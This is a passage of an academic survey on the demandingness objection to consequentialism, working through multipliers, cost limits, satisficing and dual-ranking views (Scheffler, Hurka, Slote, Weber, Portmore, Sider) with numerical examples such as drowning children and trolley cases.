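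Bruder and Tanyi concluded that the intuition behind the demandingness objection may not be widely shared. But their questions are a poor test of prerogatives, because respondents had to pick one of the two acts. Someone who thought that giving the coat away was admirable but optional could not say so, and if she would have given it away, her answer counted as agreement with consequentialism. The stories also don't distinguish a rising multiplier from a fixed one. They raised the cost to the agent, c, while the good at stake, L, stayed the same, and under either rule we would expect more people to excuse the agent as c rises. A proper test would raise both together, from headaches to lost legs, but none of the stories asked anyone to give up a limb or a life.

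The second experiment in Bruder and Tanyi's paper allowed intermediate answers. Each of 357 participants divided €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. To make the money harder to give up, the researchers had some participants list three ways they could spend it, and led some to believe they had earned it by estimating the number of dots in pictures. Participants who went through both steps intended to keep €67.50 on average and thought it reasonable to keep a little under €60. Across the whole experiment, participants thought morality allowed them to keep about €26 on average.

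Mulgan showed that if every dollar matters equally to the giver and does the same good, a fixed multiplier either requires her to give everything or lets her keep everything. Each of the hundred euros probably mattered about equally to most participants, so a rising multiplier better fits the views of those who thought they owed some of the money but not all of it. But the multiplier would have to rise noticeably over a sacrifice of less than €100, and people may simply like to split things. The average also doesn't show how many participants thought they owed only part of the money. It would be about €26 even if a quarter thought they could keep everything and the rest thought they had to give it all away.

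## Upper limits on the sacrifice morality can require

If a multiplier is finite, enough good for others will outweigh any loss to the agent, even if the multiplier rises with the sacrifice. In a footnote to *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler left open whether there are sacrifices that no amount of good for others can outweigh. He raised this alongside the question of how large the multiplier should be, and thought that almost everyone except egoists and consequentialists has to face both questions.

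Anyone who believes that morality can never require some sacrifices accepts a cost limit, K. Morality does not require a sacrifice that reaches K, however much good it would do. A multiplier instead limits the required sacrifice in proportion to the good it would do. Kagan wrote that people want to claim "a limit to what morality can require of us", which could mean either a multiplier or a cost limit.

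James Fishkin's *The Limits of Obligation*, also published in 1982, deals with sacrifices that are small individually but large in total. A limit on required sacrifice can apply to a single act or to everything a person gives up over her life.

### A limit on a single sacrifice

If we add a limit to a fixed multiplier, the agent has to do the impartially better act only if L > M × c and c < K. Otherwise she may do what she prefers.

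Suppose M is 10 and K is 2,000 units. A quick death is a loss of 1,000 units, as before, and each minute of torture before death adds 10. A woman can save a group of strangers from a quick death only by letting kidnappers kill her.

| How she would die | c | To save 5 strangers | To save 20 | To save a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly | 1,000 | She may refuse | She must accept | She must accept |
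| After 99 minutes of torture | 1,990 | She may refuse | She must accept | She must accept |
| After 100 minutes of torture | 2,000 | She may refuse | She may refuse | She may refuse |

In the last row, it makes no difference whether she would save five people or a billion. The hundredth minute makes her death only slightly worse, but it removes a duty to save a billion lives. Any exact multiplier also has a cutoff, but there a slightly larger c raises the permissible L only slightly, whereas at K the permissible L goes from 19,900 units to infinity.

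We can remove the jump by letting the multiplier grow without bound as c approaches K, for example with M(c) = 10 / (1 − c/K). This multiplier is close to 10 for small sacrifices, 20 at half of K and 100 at nine tenths of K. A cost limit is then the extreme case of the rising multiplier M(c) that Mulgan proposed. The next table shows the sacrifice below which she must help, in units of well-being.

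| Strangers at risk | M of 10, no limit | M of 10, K of 2,000 | M rising to infinity at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,961 |
| A billion | 100 billion | 2,000 | Just under 2,000 |

Under the smooth curve, the required sacrifice always increases somewhat with the number of lives at stake. But from a thousand lives to a billion, it increases by only 39 units, or about four minutes of torture. Someone who dislikes the limit because it treats those two disasters alike is unlikely to prefer the curve.

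The best argument for a limit comes from death by torture, Hurka's example of a sacrifice that morality might never require. With an M of 10 and no limit, the woman would have to accept 100 minutes of torture and death to save 21 people. A defender of the fixed multiplier could raise M to 500, which would excuse her from dying this way to save a thousand people. But she could then let 500 strangers have a headache to avoid having one herself. A limit would excuse her from the torture without changing her other duties.

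It is harder to say why the protection should be absolute. Suppose the kidnappers will torture a million other people to death in the same way unless she takes their place. With a limit of 2,000 units, she may still refuse. The horror of the death can't explain this, because each of the million faces the same one. A defender has to hold that demanding that a person undergo it herself is special in some way, and that this outweighs any number of other people's deaths.

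A limit also causes more trouble than a multiplier if the theory has no separate ban on harming people. Under Scheffler's symmetry condition, the woman could kill 19 people to escape 99 minutes of torture and death, but a billion to escape 100 minutes.

Adding a stronger duty not to kill may not be enough. Hurka imagines that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 others, and that a person's permission to save her own life is as strong as her duty to save ten. Her own survival then never justifies a killing by itself, but only because the permission has a finite strength. For costs above K, the permission would outweigh every duty it competes with, including the duty not to kill. Some philosophers believe that costs to the agent carry no weight against that duty, and a defender of the limit could reply this way. The defender would then have to explain why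 a cost that excuses a person from saving a billion lives has no weight when she considers taking one.

### How low the limit could be

Many people might accept a limit on required sacrifice when the sacrifice is torture, but some philosophers set the limit much lower. Barry and Øverland (2011) argue in *How Much for the Child?* that people do not in general have to bear more than a moderate cost to save a child's life, even when the child is dying right in front of them.

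Opponents of Barry and Øverland rely on examples in which morality seems to require a much greater sacrifice. In one, Bob has put most of his retirement savings into a Bugatti, which is now on a railway siding. A runaway train will kill a child unless Bob diverts it onto the siding, where it will wreck the car. Barry and Øverland agree that Bob must divert the train. But they argue that undue risk and cost sharing explain the most demanding cases, which therefore do not show that everyone has a demanding duty to rescue.

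We cannot tell from a verdict about one child whether the threshold is a limit or the result of a multiplier. If a moderate cost is 50 units and the child would lose 1,000, a multiplier M of 20 and a limit K of 50 both set the threshold at 50 units. If 20 children are drowning, a rescuer with an M of 20 must accept any loss smaller than her own life, but with a K of 50 she need not give up more than 50 units. Anyone who thinks she should give up more to save 20 children than to save one has a reason to prefer the multiplier, or at least a higher limit.

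The threshold may also depend on how the duty arose. In another article, Barry and Øverland distinguish assistance-based duties, which rest only on a person's ability to help at some cost, from contribution-based duties. They add that there is little agreement about how much cost an innocent bystander must bear. A limit that suits a bystander may be too generous to someone who pushed the child into the water.

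Voluntary commitments raise a similar problem. Scheffler suggested that a person who makes a promise or takes on a special obligation ordinarily gives up the right to weigh her own interests more heavily than those of the people she is bound to. For a lifeguard, M would then be 1. If the upper limit on sacrifice also lapsed, she would have to die to save two swimmers, which is more than most people expect of lifeguards. With a limit below 1,000 units, morality could require more of her than of a bystander without requiring her life.

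A limit this low must apply to the expected cost, not to the worst thing that could happen. Driving a stranger to hospital carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash. If any chance of a loss above K excused the driver, nobody would have to make the trip.

### Small demands that never stop

Most people never face dilemmas about torture or runaway trains, but they can give to famine relief every month. Noggle (*Give Till It Hurts?*, 2009) credits Fishkin with showing that even a modest duty to help becomes relentlessly demanding just because so many people are in need.

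Fishkin's argument applies even to the weaker of Singer's two principles, on which people must prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. A single gift may meet that condition even though a thousand gifts would take most of what the donor has. According to a course guide from the University at Buffalo, Fishkin also assumed that people have a "robust zone of indifference", a large area of life in which they are morally free to do as they like. Enough small duties would fill that area. Fishkin admitted, according to the guide, that he had no "defensible solution" to this problem for what he called minimal altruism.

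Garrett Cullity's *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018) distinguishes two ways a theory can be demanding. Its demands may be broad, applying to every part of life at every moment, or deep, requiring people to give up much of their own welfare. In Fishkin's problem, demands that are only broad at first become deep as they add up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a long series of ponds, each with a drowning child. Suppose the rescuer loses 5 units with each rescue and saves a child who would lose 1,000. After 200 rescues she has lost 1,000 units, as much as she would lose by dying, but the benefit is still 200 times her loss. As with repeated gifts to famine relief, a fixed multiplier of 10 never permits her to stop.

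With a limit, the verdict depends on whether we add up her losses from the rescues. No single rescue comes close to a K of 2,000, so if we judge them one by one, the series never ends either. If we judge them together, she reaches the limit after 400 rescues. A rising multiplier also gives her extra protection only if we add up her losses.

Under a fixed multiplier, the requirement to give money eventually ends, because each gift hurts the donor more than the last. A donor whose first life-saving gift reduces her well-being by 5 units may stop when the next would reduce it by 100. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her each time her spending halves, she will by then be living on about a twentieth of her original budget.

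A defender of the multiplier can accept this result. Hurka grants that this reply is more plausible than the same reply from a consequentialist, because the duty the multiplier imposes is less extreme. Cullity, however, has argued that a morality with no permissions is in a sense self-contradictory. If it is wrong for a donor to spend $1,000 on her own pleasures, it must also be wrong for the people she helps to spend it on theirs. But she can't have a duty to help others do what would be wrong for her. So both she and the people she helps may spend some of the money on themselves.

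Hurka replies that pleasure is a good in people's lives even if they were wrong to pursue it, and that the same money brings the poor more pleasure. This seems right to the extent that the duty is to produce good rather than right action. Even if Cullity's argument works, it shows only that a donor may keep something, which might be very little.

### Limits on a lifetime's sacrifice

The most direct remedy is to limit the total sacrifice that morality can require in a lifetime. If the limit is 200 units, the rescuer at the ponds may stop after 40 children. Hurka objects that someone who has reached the limit would not have to spend even $1 to save the next child. At the earlier rate of 5 units for $10,000, she would lose 0.0005 units by spending $1, so the child's loss is two million times as large as hers.

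Noggle treats beneficence as an imperfect duty in Kant's sense, which is mainly a duty to adopt an end, with some latitude about when and how far to act on it. A person could then decline some opportunities to help, as long as she did a reasonable amount over time. Defenders can answer the $1 objection by saying that someone who won't make even a minimal sacrifice to help others hasn't really made their good her end. Hurka points out that on this answer she may refuse only when helping would require a significant sacrifice. Her excuse then depends on the size of the sacrifice rather than on the latitude, and we still need to know how large the sacrifice has to be.

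Another reply is to exempt emergencies. Some philosophers think that the duty to rescue a child in front of us is separate from the general duty of beneficence and stronger than it. Hurka describes someone who passes a drowning child on her way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. Many people think she must stop for the child, although the donation would do more good. A lifetime limit could apply to donations but not to rescues. But then it would not help the rescuer at the ponds, since every rescue there is an emergency.

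Pummer proposes that a person's permission to avoid a cost grows stronger with the costs she has incurred, or will incur, by helping others over her lifetime, according to a review of his book *The Rules of Rescue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Losses from illness or bad luck would not strengthen the permission, though they may make each further gift more painful.

To compare this with a fixed lifetime limit, suppose the multiplier starts at 10 and doubles for every 50 units the agent has already sacrificed.

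| Rule | Rescues she must make at 5 units each | After that, must she spend $1 to save a child? |
|---|---|---|
| M of 10 for each rescue | All of them | Yes |
| M of 10 and a lifetime limit of 200 | 40 | No |
| M of 10, doubling with every 50 units sacrificed | 44 | Yes |

After 44 rescues she has lost 220 units and her multiplier is about 211. She no longer has a duty to make a rescue whose benefit is 200 times her loss, but she still has a duty to make one whose benefit is two million times her loss. The growing multiplier therefore ends the duty in the ordinary series at about the same point as the limit does, and it avoids the $1 objection.

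If sacrifices strengthen the permission, a lack of them may weaken it. Hurka imagines someone who has repeatedly and wrongly refused to help when others would have gained far more than ten times what she would have lost. She can now give a benefit worth nine times its cost to her. With the usual multiplier of 10 she could refuse, but her record might reduce it to 8, and then she would have to help. Hurka suggests that people who want to "give back" when they retire may be responding to such a change.

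He thinks there should be both an upper and a lower limit on what morality can require, regardless of how much a person has already done. She should not have to give up her life to save two others, even if she has done nothing so far, but she should always have to save a life if it would only dirty her clothes.

Limiting what past sacrifice can excuse partly brings back Fishkin's problem. In the example, the multiplier passes two million once she has lost about 880 units, and after that she need not spend even $1 to save a child. To preserve that duty, we must cap the multiplier. But if she must spend $1 to save a child no matter how much she has already given up, enough $1 rescues will cost her everything she has. No rule can both require her always to make a tiny sacrifice to save a life and guarantee that her total sacrifice stays below a limit.

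In practice the number of rescues is finite, and each takes time as well as money. A person who has spent most of her waking hours pulling children out of ponds loses much more by giving up another ten minutes than she lost by giving up the first ten. She therefore gets some relief under any multiplier, but only after losing most of her free time.

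## Satisficing: permission to stop at a good enough outcome

Multipliers and cost limits both depend on what the agent would have to give up. Michael Slote relaxed consequentialism in a different way in a 1984 article and his book *Common-Sense Morality and Consequentialism* (1985). On his view, called satisficing consequentialism, an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough, even if the agent could have brought about a better one without giving up anything herself.

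Slote argued for satisficing with an example of a modest pleasure. A woman has had a good lunch and isn't hungry, but she would enjoy a chocolate bar, and free ones are close by. If people must always bring about the best outcome, she acts wrongly by not taking one, which is hard to believe. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, agrees, and adds that a bystander need not fetch her the chocolate either, though he would have to help if she were miserable. Scheffler's multiplier gives the wrong result here. The woman would be better off with the chocolate and nobody else would lose anything, so her cost c is negative, and no value of M permits her to decline it.

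### Two standards of good enough

*Two kinds of satisficing* (Hurka 1990) distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". An outcome may meet an absolute standard, such as everyone, or some reasonable percentage of people, leading a reasonably good life. Or it may be good enough compared with the best the agent could have achieved. An act passes this comparative test if it achieves at least a fraction f of the largest possible improvement. Hurka's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses two thirds. If f is 1, the test is the same as consequentialism.

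The table shows how well off people must end up under each standard, on a scale from 0 to 100. The absolute standard is 60 and f is two thirds.

| Level now | Best the agent can reach | Required by the absolute standard | Required by the comparative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 70 | 100 | 70 (she need do nothing) | 90 |

Hurka finds both standards in Slote's writings. A theory that combines them requires only the lower figure in each row.

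The absolute standard does little to answer the demandingness objection. A world with famine is well below any reasonable standard, and no single donor can bring it up to one. Each donor therefore has to do everything she can, as consequentialism requires. The standard makes a difference only when people are already doing well or one agent can bring them up to it.

Hurka still finds the absolute standard attractive for happiness, since he thinks nobody has a duty to make reasonably happy people ecstatic. He rejects it for goods such as knowledge and achievement. Bach could have met any ordinary standard of achievement with little effort, but Hurka does not think this would have ended Bach's duty to develop his talent. He also rejects the comparative standard for happiness, because it would allow someone who could relieve all of a person's intense pain without any sacrifice to relieve only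 part of it.

### Six people drowning

Suppose six people are drowning and a woman on the shore can save them all by pressing a button. A second button would save only four. If f is two thirds, she may press either. Her c is 0 and L is two lives, so she may let two people die even though saving them would require no sacrifice from her.

Now suppose there are no buttons, and she can save them only by swimming out, which will kill her. If she stays on the shore, she achieves none of the possible improvement, so she has to go. Hurka observes that she may have to save only four of the six at the cost of her life. He doesn't count her own death. An impartial sum does, so saving all six is an improvement of five lives. Two thirds of five is three and a third, and saving four people improves things by only three, so she must save at least five.

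Any f above zero, however low, requires her to die even for two strangers, because she achieves none of the improvement by refusing. But a drowning woman may be permitted to save herself. If she can save either herself or two strangers, and all three will die if she does nothing, saving herself achieves half of the best improvement, which is enough if f is a half. In both cases, the woman dies if she helps and the two strangers die if she doesn't. The cases differ only in whether she would survive by doing nothing, and it is hard to see why that should decide whether she has to die.

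These results follow from what the fraction measures. G is the improvement the best act would make, counted impartially. An act P falls short of the best act by L − c, and the comparative test allows a shortfall of up to (1 − f) × G. We can write each rule as consequentialism plus an extra allowance.

| Rule | Largest permissible L |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism | c |
| Comparative satisficing | c + (1 − f) × G |
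| Multiplier | c + (M − 1) × c |

Under a multiplier, the allowance grows with the agent's sacrifice and disappears when she would lose nothing. Satisficing instead makes it a share of the good at stake, G, so it doubles when G doubles and remains even when she would lose nothing. If f is two thirds, an agent who could put the whole universe to good use would be permitted to waste a third of it on a whim.

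### Gratuitously bad acts

Ben Bradley argued in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that satisficing permits people to actively prevent good outcomes, even when they would lose nothing by leaving things alone. Suppose 95 of the 100 people in a village lead good lives, and an outcome is good enough if 90 do. Satisficing would permit a villager to ruin five of those lives for no reason, because the outcome would still be good enough.

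The comparative standard has a similar fault. Suppose a rescuer raises a platform under the six drowning people and then tips two of them back into the water. Four survive, which is two thirds of the best improvement. A defender could judge the tipping as a separate act, which only makes things worse and so fails the test. But the verdict then depends on how we divide up the rescuer's actions, and a single pull of a lever could both raise the platform and tip the two off, leaving no separate act to judge.

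Objections of this kind turned many philosophers against satisficing consequentialism. Slater writes in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that philosophers have widely rejected the theory for more than twenty years.

Slote accepted that people may choose a worse option even when a better one would require no sacrifice. In his examples, the woman who leaves the chocolate gives up a pleasure of her own, and the bystander fails to improve the life of someone who is already content. Neither case suggests that a person may ruin a stranger's life. A satisficer could add a separate ban on harming people, which would rule out what the villager and the rescuer with the platform do. But the ban would not apply to the woman at the buttons, who harms nobody when she saves four people instead of six.

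Another option is to give satisficing a smaller role, in which it doesn't determine which acts are wrong. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, suggests that it might describe what each person has a basic moral claim to, as part of a theory of justice. He also mentions that it could be a rule of thumb for people with little time to deliberate, though he doubts it would be the best one.

### Adding the cost to the rule

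Weber argues that satisficing limits how much good an agent must do, while the demandingness objection is about how much she must sacrifice, and the two need not go together. A low standard may let her pass up an enormous good that she could bring about with almost no sacrifice, and a high standard may require her to make a great sacrifice for a slightly better outcome.

Richard Yetter Chappell therefore applied the threshold to the agent's burden instead of the outcome. On his view, as Weber presents it, an agent may do less than the best only if every better act would be both excessively burdensome and more burdensome than the one she does. The woman at the buttons must now save all six, because doing so is no harder than saving four, but the woman who would die may stay on the shore. Her permission depends on what she would lose, so it is a prerogative. When the act she prefers is no burden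 to her, the rule amounts to a cost limit K combined with a multiplier of 1. She must do the best act if its burden is below K, and may refuse it if its burden is above K, whatever the stakes.

Weber thinks Chappell's rule is too strict below the limit and too lax above it. In one of his examples, he has a spare bouquet that his elderly neighbour would enjoy a little, but the weather is bad and his chair is comfortable. Taking her the flowers is no great burden, so on Chappell's view he must do it. In another, he is stuck on a railway track and can avoid being crushed only by blowing up a crowded express train. Chappell's view allows him to blow it up.

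A third case illustrates an objection of Slater's. A runaway trolley is about to kill a group of people, and the only person who can stop it has a leg caught in a bear trap. If he tears himself free, he will lose the leg. He can then push a heavy man off the nearer bridge into the trolley's path, or hobble a little further and push a sandbag off another bridge. Using the sandbag would spare the man's life but give the rescuer a few more moments of pain. Losing a leg already exceeds the limit, and the longer walk is slightly more burdensome, so Chappell's rule permits him to kill the man.

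Weber's alternative, ratio satisficing, sets no fixed limit on burdens. If a better act is more burdensome, the agent must do it when the extra good divided by the extra burden is high enough. If it is no more burdensome, she must do it anyway. The table compares the rules, assuming that a life is worth 1,000 units, f is two thirds, K is 500 units and Weber's ratio is 9. Taking the flowers is a burden of 1 unit and benefits the neighbour by 3, and the train carries 300 people.

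| Case | Comparative satisficing | Chappell's burden limit | Weber's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six drowning, rescue is free | May save only four | Must save six | Must save six |
| Six drowning, rescue is fatal | Must go | May refuse | May refuse |
| Flowers for the neighbour | Must take them | Must take them | May stay in |
| Blowing up the train | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

Weber calls his rule "structurally identical" to Scheffler's theory. The two match algebraically if burdens are losses of well-being. The extra good done by the better act, counted impartially, is L − c and the extra burden is c, so the ratio is (L − c)/c, or L/c − 1. A ratio of 9 is therefore equivalent to a multiplier of 10. Once the threshold measures good against cost, the fraction f plays no role, and satisficing becomes Scheffler's prerogative. The rule also no longer permits the choice in Slote's first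 example. The woman after lunch would be better off with the chocolate at no loss to anyone, so she must take it, unless reaching for it counts as a burden.

Weber thinks ratio satisficing is justified differently from Scheffler's view. He takes Scheffler to be revising the utilitarian account of value or of what people have most reason to do, whereas ratio satisficing concerns only which acts deserve moral blame. A utilitarian could then say that the woman on the shore has most reason to swim out and die, but that nobody may fairly blame her if she doesn't. Chappell defends a similar combination in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* (2019), where satisficing determines what is obligatory and maximising determines what there is most reason to do. Weber overstates the contrast about value, because Scheffler keeps an impartial ranking of outcomes. But the contrast gives utilitarians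 a reason to adopt a multiplier, which Scheffler's own defence does not.

Because Weber's rule is the same as Scheffler's, it has the same difficulties. One of Weber's arguments against a fixed limit on burdens is that common sense forbids killing a stranger to get a drug that would save one's own life. But his own rule allows this, side effects aside, because, like Scheffler's, it counts a killing as no worse than any other death.

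The rule handles small differences between good causes less well than Weber hopes. He describes a donor who gives away all her savings and prefers a charity researching the illness her mother dreamed of eradicating, though another charity would do slightly more good. Weber holds that she may follow her preference because the extra good may be too small to justify even a minor burden. Whether it is too small depends on the size of the difference. If the other charity would save one more life, and she would lose 5 units of satisfaction by giving to it, the ratio is 199 and the rule requires her to switch.

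Weber also defends keeping the ratio constant. Suppose each €50 donation saves a life. If the first is obligatory, a constant ratio seems to make the twenty-first obligatory too. Ulla Wessels has proposed a "bulk discount" for people who already carry heavy burdens, but Weber replies that none is needed, because each further €50 reduces the donor's well-being more than the one before. His reply works for money, time and other resources that people miss more as they run out. It does not answer the objection about headaches and lost legs, where both sides of the ratio are already measured in well-being.

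## Dual-ranking views: two rankings of acts instead of one

Scheffler's rule allows an agent to give her own good extra weight but doesn't require her to. In a simpler theory without this permission, the agent would weigh once her reason to pursue her own good against her reason to promote the good of everyone. She would have to act on the stronger reason, and would have a choice only when neither was stronger.

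### Weighing the two reasons once

If an agent's reasons to benefit herself and to benefit others have exact weights, she has a choice only at a single ratio, such as one unit for herself against ten for others, as Kagan pointed out in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). Derek Parfit avoided this result in *On What Matters* (2011) by holding that the two reasons compare only imprecisely. Suppose her reason to gain one unit is stronger than her reason to give others fewer than five units, and weaker than her reason to give them more than twenty. Between five and twenty, neither reason is stronger. They aren't exactly equal either, because then one more unit for others would make the reason to benefit them stronger, and it doesn't. She may therefore do either act when others would gain nine, ten or eleven units.

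Hurka and Esther Shubert objected to this answer in 2012, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports. People plausibly can't weigh such reasons exactly, but that shows only that an agent may not know what she must do. For her to have a real choice, the reasons themselves must lack exact weights. The answer therefore seems to imply that people would have no prerogatives if reasons turned out to have exact weights. Scheffler's rule doesn't raise this worry, because it leaves her a range of choices even if M, his multiplier on the agent's own interests, is exact.

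A band from five to twenty also makes some of the best acts wrong. Suppose the agent can have nine units for herself or give another person ten. Giving the ten is better by one unit, but ten is only about 1.1 times nine, far below the band, so her reason to help herself is stronger and giving would be wrong. Most people who deny that morality always requires the best act still think that, restrictions aside, morality never forbids the best act.

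A defender of imprecision could extend the band down to a ratio of one. The view would then agree with a multiplier of 20. But the imprecision would have to stop exactly where the two outcomes are equally good, and nothing about imprecision explains why it should stop there.

### Portmore's two rankings

Douglas Portmore keeps the idea that the agent has only reasons to weigh, but uses it differently. He first argued in *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation* (2003) that even a theory requiring agents to bring about the best available state of affairs can allow them to choose between their own interests and the impersonal good. He then developed the theory in *Dual-ranking act-consequentialism* (2008) and the book *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011).

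In Portmore's *Précis* of the book, an act is permissible if and only if the agent has no alternative that she has "both more moral reason and more reason, all things considered, to perform". The first ranking counts only moral reasons, such as the good an act would do for others. The second also counts non-moral reasons, such as the agent's own interests. An act is wrong only if a single alternative ranks above it on both.

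Suppose the agent's non-moral reason to gain a unit of good for herself is twice as strong as her moral reason to give someone else a unit. The table shows the scores of the options in two choices.

| Option | Moral reason | Reason, all things considered |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: nine units for her | 0 | 18 |
| First choice: ten units for another | 10 | 10 |
| Second choice: ten units for her | 0 | 20 |
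| Second choice: nine units for another | 9 | 9 |

In the first choice, giving the ten units ranks higher on moral reason, and keeping the nine ranks higher all things considered. Neither act ranks lower on both, so she may do either. This is an agent-favouring permission, because she may prefer her own smaller good. In the second choice she may again do either, although giving now produces less good overall. This is an agent-sacrificing permission, because she may prefer the other person's smaller good to her own larger one. If she could have one unit herself or give another person a hundred, giving would rank higher both on moral reason (100 to 0) and all things considered (100 to 2), so she would have to give.

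The second permission depends on leaving her own good out of the moral ranking. If that ranking were impartial, keeping the ten units would rank above giving the nine both morally and all things considered, so giving would be wrong. In Portmore's example, a woman uses her last dose of painkillers on a stranger's mild headache instead of her own worse one. He says that she has more moral reason to treat the stranger but more reason, all things considered, to treat herself. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own good can give her moral reasons, and anyone who thinks it can needs another explanation of why the woman may give the dose away.

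Dual-ranking views have no difficulty with Slote's chocolate bar case, which is a problem for the multiplier. Whether the woman takes the free chocolate affects nobody else, so taking it and declining it tie on moral reason. She has more reason, all things considered, to take it, but declining would be wrong only if taking it ranked higher on both rankings.

The theory can also require acts that don't produce the most good. Portmore imagines that he can either save his own daughter or ensure that a stranger saves the stranger's daughter, who is slightly more gifted and would add slightly more good to the world. He thinks a father has both more moral reason and more reason overall to want his own daughter to live, so he must save her. If he had only a prerogative to save her, he would be free to help the stranger instead.

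### Sider's version and its size

The use of two rankings is older than Portmore's theory. Sider (1993), in *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice*, used them to explain why people may neglect their own good but not other people's. In one of his cases, a man called Gallant would get five units of pleasure from a film but stays at home. He may be foolish, but he does nothing wrong. In another, Gallant wants to see the film and Goofus has a ticket that only Gallant can use. Goofus acts wrongly when he tears it up out of spite, although Gallant loses the same five units of pleasure as in the first case.

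Sider first considered a rule telling each agent to do whatever is best for everyone except herself. This rule excuses Gallant, but it would require a person to suffer 20 units of pain to spare someone else one unit of inconvenience. Sider thought that she may do this but doesn't have to. He therefore ranked acts once by their total value and once by their value to everyone except the agent, and called an act wrong only if some alternative was better on both rankings. Enduring the pain is better for others and avoiding it is better in total, so both are permissible.

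In *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, Splawn (2001) argued that Sider's attempt fails and that no theory still recognisable as act-utilitarianism could succeed. Ashford partly defended Sider in *A Response to Splawn*. She held that his view does require an agent to maximise overall welfare, excluding only her own, but agreed that it misses some common-sense intuitions about self and others.

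On Sider's view, however, a woman who can save either herself or two strangers must save the strangers and die, because saving them is better in total and better for everyone except her. In general, an agent may refuse a sacrifice only if others would lose no more from her refusal than she would lose from the sacrifice (L ≤ c), which is the limit consequentialism already sets. A dual-ranking view can therefore give an agent unlimited freedom to sacrifice herself without giving her any prerogative to favor herself.

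According to Meacham's *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, Portmore's 2008 paper discusses a theory called "Schefflerian utilitarianism", which ranks acts both by the good of others and by the good of others plus ten times the agent's own. When there are only two options, an act is wrong if the other scores higher on both rankings. The multiplier can therefore permit the agent to favor her own good over a greater good for others.

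Let P again be the act the agent prefers and A the impartially better act, which would leave her worse off by c and save others from losing L. A ranks above P on the first ranking if L is greater than 0, and on the second if L is greater than 10 × c. When c is greater than 0, meeting the second condition guarantees meeting the first, so P is wrong exactly when L is greater than 10 × c. This is Scheffler's rule with an M of ten. When c is 0, the two conditions are the same, and she must help if others would otherwise lose anything.

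The two theories disagree only about giving up one's own good when doing so is not impartially best. The table compares them with Sider's.

| Choice | Scheffler, M of 10 | Sider | Schefflerian utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for her or ten for another | Either | Must give the ten | Either |
| Ten for her or nine for another | Must keep the ten | Either | Either |
| Her life or two strangers' | Either | Must save the strangers | Either |
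| Her life or eleven strangers' | Must save the strangers | Must save the strangers | Must save the strangers |
| A free chocolate or nothing | Must take it | Either | Either |

The second and third columns have the same structure, but in the second ranking Sider counts the agent's own good once and Schefflerian utilitarianism counts it ten times. In choices between two acts, the second ranking could equally well use a weight that rises with the sacrifice, or one that becomes infinite at a cost limit. Having two rankings explains why the agent may choose either act, but only the weight determines how much others may lose.

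Portmore does not say what the weight is. In the *Précis* he admits he has no general account of what people have reason to desire, and doubts there is one. Two people could accept his whole theory and still disagree about whether the woman must die for three strangers or only for a thousand.

If there is any limit on self-sacrifice, the first ranking needs a weight too. As it stands, a person may die to spare a stranger a headache, because dying is better for others. Hurka suggests that common sense may condemn preferring another person's vastly smaller good to one's own. Suppose the first ranking counts the agent's own good at a tenth of its value instead of ignoring it. She may still give up ten units to provide nine, since 9 outweighs 1. But she may not give up a life worth 1,000 units to spare someone one unit of pain, since 100 outweighs 1. Her prerogative to favour herself doesn't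 change, but the chocolate becomes compulsory again, because eating it ranks higher on both rankings. It is therefore hard to limit self-sacrifice this way without also making it wrong to pass up a small pleasure.

### Counting the same reason twice

When the woman weighs her life against the strangers', her moral reason to save them counts in the moral ranking and again in the overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks what justifies this, apart from a wish to match people's intuitions about cases. The same question arises for any theory that weighs an agent's reasons together and then compares the result with one of those reasons alone.

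Portmore's answer is moral rationalism, the view that morality can require an act only if the agent has decisive reason, all things considered, to do it. In *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism* he describes a utopia in which everyone is rich and happy. He owns two ordinary computers and a small laptop for travelling, and someone even better off, who already has four computers, would enjoy the laptop slightly more. Utilitarianism requires him to hand it over. The sacrifice is small, but he doesn't have decisive reason to make it, so if moral rationalism is true, utilitarianism is false.

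If he is right about this, we need the overall ranking as well as the moral ranking to determine what is morally required. A moral requirement needs the support of the agent's moral reasons, since otherwise it would not be moral. It also needs the support of her reasons as a whole, since otherwise she could reasonably refuse. The strangers' lives then count twice because a requirement has to pass both tests, which seems reasonable.

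But the reply works only if moral rationalism is true. Portmore notes that Sidgwick and Singer accept that utilitarianism can require more than people have decisive reason to do, but don't see this as an objection, because they think morality can require more than reason does. Portmore argues against them that an act is wrong only if someone who did it freely and knowingly would deserve blame, and that she would deserve blame only if she lacked sufficient reason to do it. His reason for the second claim is that people are open to blame only if they can respond to reasons. It would be strange, he thinks, if someone could use that ability flawlessly and be led by it to do something blameworthy.

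Joshua Gert rejects the second step. A student who cheats in his last exam to avoid another semester at college acts wrongly, but Gert does not think the student is rationally required to refrain. Portmore replies that he and Gert have conflicting intuitions. If Portmore sees sufficient reason to cheat, such as when a life depends on it, he thinks cheating is permissible.

This disagreement matters because, on the rule, the act an agent has most reason to do is never wrong. Portmore describes Anita, who needs a heart transplant and could get one by murdering her estranged uncle, whose tissue matches hers. He says that she arguably has no decisive reason to murder him. On his rule, however, the murder is wrong only if she has more reason, all things considered, to die than to kill. That may well be true, but it is harder to defend because a person's own life has enough weight to let her refuse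 to die for several strangers. A supporter of the rule must show that the reason against killing is much stronger than the reason to save a life, and that it counts in the overall ranking as well as the moral one.

### Are heroes irrational?

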